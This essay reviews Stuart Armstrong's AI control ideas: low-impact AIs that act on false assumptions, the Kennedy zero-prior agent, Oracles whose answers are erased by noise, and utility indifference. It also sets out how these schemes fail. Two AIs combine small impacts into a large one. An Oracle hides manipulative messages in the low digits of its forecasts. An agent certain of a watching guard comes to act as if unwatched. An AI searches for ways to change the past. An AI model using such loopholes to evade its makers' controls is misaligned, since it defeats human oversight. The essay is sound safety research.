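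A reader of the forum post asked why the second AI should be mentioned at all, instead of just asking for the x-coordinate. But a clever low-impact AI would guess that someone else was supplying the y-coordinate, and would then refuse. Another reader pointed out that if the makers can get an AI to act on any assumption they choose, they don't need two coordinates. Armstrong replied that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world" is hard to define. Low impact seems easier to define, and a false assumption is much easier, so he wanted to combine those two to get the same result.

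One reader found a more serious problem. Alice plans for a world that the asteroid is about to hit, so she gives little weight to harms that the impact would wipe out. In the reader's example, the AI runs a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and sells only to people who would have left their money in savings until the asteroid arrived. In reality the laser works, so the scheme carries on. Measuring variables that cover the time before the impact would reveal many such plans, but the AI in this example picks its customers to avoid leaving a trace in that period.

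Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's announcement *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), doubted that the coordinate was safe. She argued that if people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, an Oracle that only does mathematics can solve the problem. If the AI has to work out the physics, a "correct" coordinate might exploit an unintended way of influencing the world. Another commenter replied that the asteroid was only meant to show how two uncoordinated AIs can combine their small impacts.

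### When the robots can see each other

Alice and Bob can manage with false assumptions because neither ever observes the other. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that the scheme breaks down if they are robots that walk around and see each other. Alice then has to act as if Bob were off while watching Bob walk up to the laser, and has to come up with complicated explanations, perhaps an impostor or a faulty camera. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the robots' behaviour is likely to become undefined, and that they will probably not aim the laser. (Armstrong examined separately how such an agent settles down as the evidence against its assumption grows.)

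A false miracle on Bob's wire would be a simpler explanation than an impostor, but it would not get the laser aimed correctly. Bob would then be on in the worlds Alice cares about, so a correct x-coordinate would save the Earth, and the impact penalty would stop Alice from giving it.

In the proposed repair, Alice uses the case where Bob is off to learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world" or "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". Alice would then write these concepts into a robot, which could still follow them after meeting Bob's robot. The concepts must not include "don't aim the laser correctly", so the makers could exempt correct aiming, as with the stocks.

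The harder problem is a concept such as "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts". Its impact is perfectly low when Bob is off, and Alice has no reason to prefer a better concept because her utility is constant whenever Bob is on. In *High impact from low impact, continued*, Armstrong had called a similar possibility a critical flaw. There, Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinates if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on.

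People would reject the nuclear war concept as artificial, but a rule that does so is hard to write. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the invented colour "grue". In Armstrong's version, "grue" means green if some fact holds and blue if it doesn't, and "bleen" means the reverse. Grue looks like a patchwork of two ordinary colours to us, but someone who grew up with grue and bleen would see green as the patchwork, since it means grue if the fact holds and bleen if it doesn't.

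The makers also can't just forbid the AI to mention the troublesome fact. In *The president didn't die*, Armstrong considers an AI that is known to behave well if the US president dies on 1 April. The vice president would start a nuclear war if in power, so the AI has a rule to launch a coup if the vice president takes over. If the president dies, this rule has the same effect as a rule to launch a coup on 2 April, but the second rule is disastrous if the president lives. An AI forbidden to refer to the death could still refer to news reports of it.

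Armstrong tried to define natural concepts by how they respond to evidence. Write B for "Bob is on" and Z for the concept. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* uses the quantity

log [P(B and Z) × P(not B and not Z) / (P(B and not Z) × P(not B and Z))],

with every probability conditional on the evidence. This measures how closely Z and B are linked, and Armstrong prefers concepts for which it varies least from one body of evidence to another. If Z is simply "there is a nuclear war", the sight of a peaceful city makes Z unlikely whether or not Bob is on, so the link need not change much. If Z is the nuclear war concept above, a peaceful city means that Z holds only if Bob is off, and a ruined one means that Z holds only if Bob is on. The quantity swings from hugely negative to hugely positive, so the test rejects the concept.

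Armstrong added a limit. Bob's presence must not change the probability of any values of the chosen concepts by more than a factor of 100. Aiming the laser changes the chance of an impact by a factor of about 10 in this version, so the robot is allowed to take the asteroid into account. Alice's robot is vastly more likely to see Bob's robot if Bob is on, so it must not react to seeing it. One objection in the discussion was that the limit would also allow a hundredfold rise in the chance of nuclear war. Another suggestion was to set the limit at 2 and exempt the asteroid's fate, but the reply was that this "might be the fatal flaw". Armstrong was not sure that the idea was sound.

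The laser scheme was an attempt to divide AI alignment into simpler problems. He kept working on how to carry concepts safely into new situations, and by 2026, in *Value generalisation theory of change*, he was arguing that nobody can make such a division without solving alignment.

### If the signal really failed

The AI measures its impact against a baseline in which people have just seen it fail to start for an almost impossible reason. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, from March 2015, Armstrong worries that these people might decide all their models of the world are wrong and behave wildly, or might be embarrassed and simply turn the AI on again. The baseline would then be either a world in chaos or a world with the AI running, in which case anything the restarted AI would have done counts as no change. Arbital describes the same effect with two AIs that share a task, where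 each would take over if the other failed. Each concludes that it makes almost no difference, even though their combined impact is very large.

Armstrong's fix is to send the signal through two filters. The first, Y, lets it through 99% of the time. The second, X, is the original one and blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The AI can tell the two kinds of failure apart, but people can't. The first filter blocks the signal with probability 0.01, and the second does so with probability 0.99ε, so people who see a failure should conclude that

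P(not Y | not Y or not X) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε.

If ε is 10⁻²⁰, the chance that the near-impossible event really happened is about 10⁻¹⁸. People will therefore assume that the first filter blocked the signal and behave accordingly, even in the world the AI uses as its baseline. A failure with a chance of one in a hundred won't shake their view of physics. It is also likely enough for them to plan ahead, for instance with insurance or a binding commitment not to try again at once. (For a baseline alone, the makers could perhaps drop the gas and use the first filter, because the comparison works just as well with a failure rate of 1%.)

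Armstrong rules out this method where a failure would be extremely dangerous, such as one that unleashes a hostile AI. An asteroid strike is surely that dangerous too. With a 1% filter on each signal, Alice and Bob would both start only about 98% of the time, and in the other 2% people would have to keep their promise and let the asteroid hit. Alice would know that people would almost certainly start the AIs again instead.

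## An agent that can never accept that Kennedy was shot

Alice's robot had to act as if Bob were off while Bob's robot stood in front of it. In April 2016, Armstrong worked out how such an agent would change as evidence against its assumption accumulated. In his essay *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events*, he imagines an agent whose prior probability, the one it starts with before looking at the evidence, is zero for anyone having assassinated President Kennedy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence. Zero times any factor is still zero, so no film, witness or autopsy can change this agent's view.

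### From faked films to a single miracle

If the agent ran Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home, because it would believe that nobody could assassinate him. Straight after the shooting, it would reject all evidence of the assassination, concluding that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded, and the body belonged to a twin or an actor. It would even decide that the rival conspiracy theories had been planted, because they all agree that somebody killed the president.

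The agent then tries to expose the fakers, fails, and stops expecting anyone to confess. It even starts to expect new evidence to favour an assassination, because conspirators who have been this thorough will probably stay thorough. If it investigates long enough, it comes to consider a perfect conspiracy less likely than a miracle, such as Oswald missing just as the president's head exploded from unrelated natural causes.

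Suppose the agent at first thinks a conspiracy is 10¹⁴ times as likely as such a miracle, and each check it makes has a 10% chance of exposing a conspiracy if there is one. Every check that finds nothing multiplies those odds by 0.9, so the miracle becomes the likelier explanation after 306 checks. If the conspirators were more careful and each check had only a 1% chance of exposing them, it would take about 3,200. In the first case, the agent initially thinks the next check has a 10% chance of exposing a fake. This falls to 5% when the two explanations are equally likely, and then towards zero, which is roughly what everybody else expects.

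Once the agent has accepted one miracle, it has to consider others. It looks for them, finds none, and concludes that there was a single unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace. It then predicts almost the same future as someone who believes the standard story.

In the discussion of the essay, Armstrong said that the agent's errors are worst after moderate investigation. Simply disbelieving in the assassination makes little difference to most people's lives. A little investigation leads the agent to believe in a superbly efficient government conspiracy, and a lot leads it to believe in miracles generally. The errors matter most when a prediction depends on the assassination and the agent has few other relevant cases to learn from. Another participant pointed out that people can undo a faulty chain of reasoning. An agent that changes its beliefs only by Bayes' rule can't do that once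 a probability is zero.

Armstrong's lesson is that a false assumption may stop controlling an agent even if the agent never gives it up. Suppose an AI is built to be certain that a guard is watching. If nothing it does ever brings a response, it will come to act as if the guard never responds, which is much like having no guard. The same process was useful for the AI at the end of the wire, because once "ON" arrived, a single false miracle let it work sensibly with the second AI.

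### Building the scrambling point

Armstrong calls the Kennedy agent's final miracle a scrambling point, a random event that breaks the link between past and future. A past in which somebody killed Kennedy and a past in which nobody did both lead to the same future, where everything looks as if somebody had killed him. The agent's false belief changes what it thinks happened in the past but doesn't change its predictions.

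An Oracle needs the reverse. It should choose its answer for a future in which nobody reads it, but believe nothing strange about the world up to that point. Write X for the answer going unread, B for any fact from before that moment and A for any fact from after it. The makers want

P(B|X) ≈ P(B),

while P(A|X) can differ from P(A). (Armstrong's own X is the message being read. But people almost always read the message, so assuming that they do changes hardly any probability. The condition only has force for the opposite case.)

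Suppose an Oracle forecasts share prices, and its readers decide for themselves whether to look. One day in a hundred brings a financial crisis, and on those days they are too busy to look half the time. On other days they skip one answer in a thousand. The probability of a crisis, given that nobody reads the answer, is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

An Oracle that answers as if nobody will read it would therefore give a forecast suited to a crisis, even though a crisis has only a 1% chance of happening. If a quantum measurement decides whether people see the answer, the probability of a crisis given X stays at 1%. This is why Armstrong repeatedly proposes sending messages down noisy wires or making them depend on quantum events. An Oracle's makers can build in a scrambling point in advance, whereas the Kennedy agent finds its own after a long search.

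The noise doesn't have to be truly random, as long as the AI can't work out the result. A chaotic process might work, but a very intelligent AI may be better at predicting chaos than its makers think. For example, the erasure might depend on turbulence in a tank of gas, and the Oracle might be able to calculate from the morning's readings that its answer will get through. Most worlds in which the gas erases the answer would then be worlds in which the readings were wrong. The Oracle would therefore act as if its instruments had failed or somebody had tampered with them, much like the Kennedy agent in its first weeks.

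Armstrong also notes that the Kennedy agent will eventually find its scrambling point if the world is complex and random enough, whereas the Oracle's device has to work the same way in every realistic past. That is harder when erasures are extremely rare. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a saboteur has rigged the device to erase every answer. If an honest device erases one answer in a thousand, the probability of sabotage after an erasure is only about 0.1%, but if it erases one in 10²⁰, sabotage is almost certain. With the gas, the makers would have to define the miracle so that sabotage doesn't count.

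### Changing a belief and changing a reward

The Kennedy agent has a false belief, whereas the AI at the wire has true beliefs and a utility function that is constant in most worlds. Armstrong had compared the two methods in March 2015, in *Utility vs Probability*. Take an event X that the AI can't affect, and two possible actions. Let D be the utility the AI gains by choosing the first action over the second if X happens, and D′ the gain if X doesn't happen. The AI prefers the first action when

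P(X) × D + P(not X) × D′ > 0.

Doubling the odds of X doubles the weight of D relative to D′. Doubling the utility of every world where X is true has the same effect on the choice but keeps the probabilities accurate. The wire is the extreme case, where D′ is always zero.

A critic asked for any case in which changing an AI's utility would lead to different behaviour than giving it false beliefs. If there was none, the critic argued, one method could hardly be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong admitted that he preferred to change utility mainly because every suggestion he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He added that changing one probability means adjusting many others to keep them consistent. The critic replied that multiplying the probability of every world with X by the same factor does this automatically, and is equivalent to Armstrong's change in utility.

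In the Kennedy discussion, Armstrong offered a case where the methods do come apart. Suppose an AI starts with a probability of 2/3 that a coin will land heads. As it studies the coin and the physics of tossing, its probability moves towards 1/2 and the makers' influence fades. Suppose instead that the makers leave its beliefs alone and double its reward in worlds where the coin lands heads. If p is the probability of heads and a correct bet normally pays 1, betting on heads is worth 2p and betting on tails is worth 1 − p. The AI bets on heads whenever

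2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

However much the agent studies, a fair coin still gives it 1 for betting on heads and 0.5 for betting on tails, so it bets as if heads had a probability of 2/3.

This doesn't quite refute the critic, because Armstrong and the critic had different changes of belief in mind. Armstrong's prior of 2/3 is an opinion about the coin, perhaps that it is weighted, and evidence can correct that opinion. The critic's method doubles the odds of heads whatever the coin is like, so an AI altered this way would learn that the coin is fair and still give heads a probability of 2/3. The change would therefore last as long as a doubled reward.

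Armstrong made an exception for changes that set a probability or a utility to zero. In *The germ of an idea* he says utility indifference is often equivalent to having incorrect beliefs, "but less fragile than that". Indifference is less fragile in the coin example, but evidence can't change a prior of zero either. The Kennedy agent is therefore a good guide to how an AI would behave if its utility were constant across all worlds where somebody killed Kennedy, provided the AI can't change the past.

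An observer might not be able to tell the two AIs apart. As one commenter noted, the second AI's statements are also actions, so if someone asks whether the unlikely event will happen, it will tend to say yes. Its makers would have to examine its internal probability estimates to find out what it really expects.

### If somebody reads the message anyway

A commenter called V_V thought that no such scheme could give reliable control. An Oracle that has to assume its message never gets through might infer that its users can see the message some other way, perhaps by reading its mind before the message reaches the noisy channel. Or it might infer that they are questioning an exact copy of it. Because identical programs give identical answers, it would control the copy's answers too. In either case, it would have a reason to manipulate its users.

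Armstrong answered that he was changing the Oracle's utility, not its beliefs. Another commenter thought this missed the point. The commenter argued that an Oracle that believed noise destroys its message would infer that some unknown process lets the users work out what the message was, and would therefore alter the message to influence them. If the method makes the Oracle behave exactly as if it had that belief, it will alter the message too.

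Armstrong's reply depends on timing. Let V be the set of worlds where X happens, and W the much smaller set where both X and Y happen. The Oracle cares only about V. Suppose W makes up a billionth of V, and altering the message gains 1,000 in W but costs 1 in the rest of V. Before anyone reads the message, altering it is worth about

10⁻⁹ × 1,000 − 1 ≈ −1,

so the Oracle leaves the message alone. If it then sees that people have read the message, the only worlds it still cares about are in W, and manipulation is worth 1,000. Armstrong and the other commenter ended in agreement. The Oracle behaves as its makers want until it sees evidence that someone has read its message, and by then they must have switched it off, reset it or changed its motives.

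This answers V_V's claim that the Oracle would start out favouring strange explanations. If the noise is independent of everything else, assuming that it strikes makes mind-reading no more likely. But the calculation also depends on manipulation lowering the Oracle's expected score, and sometimes the reduction is tiny. For example, the Oracle designed by Armstrong and O'Rourke, which is scored by squared error after an erasure, might forecast a price with a variance of 100. Hiding a message in the last digits might change the forecast by a millionth, which would lower the expected score by 10⁻¹². If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone will read the message anyway and make the forecast come true, it could raise the expected score by up to 10⁻⁷. The makers could prevent this by rounding the answers.

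V_V also objected that the makers' definition of a read message was probably too narrow, so a message could count as unread and still influence the world. Armstrong's sets don't resolve this. If an engineer can see a draft before it reaches the device, then Y isn't a rare coincidence, and the Oracle has an ordinary reason to influence the engineer. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, a running list of his proposals, Armstrong insists that people who want an AI to have a property must define it and code it, and can't assume the AI will have it by default. The possibility of copies also remains, and it raises the same questions about decision-making as the Oracles that reward one another.

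Resetting suits an Oracle. The 2017 Oracle shuts down before people read its answer, so it never sees that its assumption was false. The next question comes with a new random event, so the assumption is again about the future. The Oracle may even learn from a newspaper that people acted on last week's answer, since this gives it no information about today's measurement. But a robot that has to keep working beside another robot can't restart whenever it sees the other one. Armstrong thought some agents might have to continue as the Kennedy agent does.

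### Trying to undo the assassination

The commenter who had pressed Armstrong about Y and Z also noted that an AI that cares only about worlds where nobody killed Kennedy could try to turn this world into one of them. Changing the past seems extremely improbable, but after enough investigation, so does every other way Kennedy could have escaped assassination. The AI might therefore devote itself to looking for a way to change the past.

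The agent with a prior of zero has no such motive, because it is already certain that nobody killed Kennedy. Changing an AI's beliefs can therefore have different effects from changing its utility. *Utility vs Probability* shows that the two are equivalent only if the AI can't affect X. For an AI that can, Armstrong suggests adding a constant to the utility of worlds with X, chosen so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not X happens and has no reason to interfere. To choose that constant, the makers need access to the AI's own probability estimates.

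Without that correction, how tempting the search is depends on the probability of the undetectable miracle. More evidence makes a conspiracy less likely, but it can't make this miracle less likely relative to the standard story, because both predict the same evidence. Suppose the miracle has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the constant utility is 0, and the AI can do equally well in any world where nobody killed Kennedy. It will then give up its ordinary work for the search only if it thinks the chance of success is above 10⁻²⁰. Most physicists would say that nobody can change the past, but it is hard to be sure enough of anything in physics to put the chance of being wrong below 10⁻²⁰.
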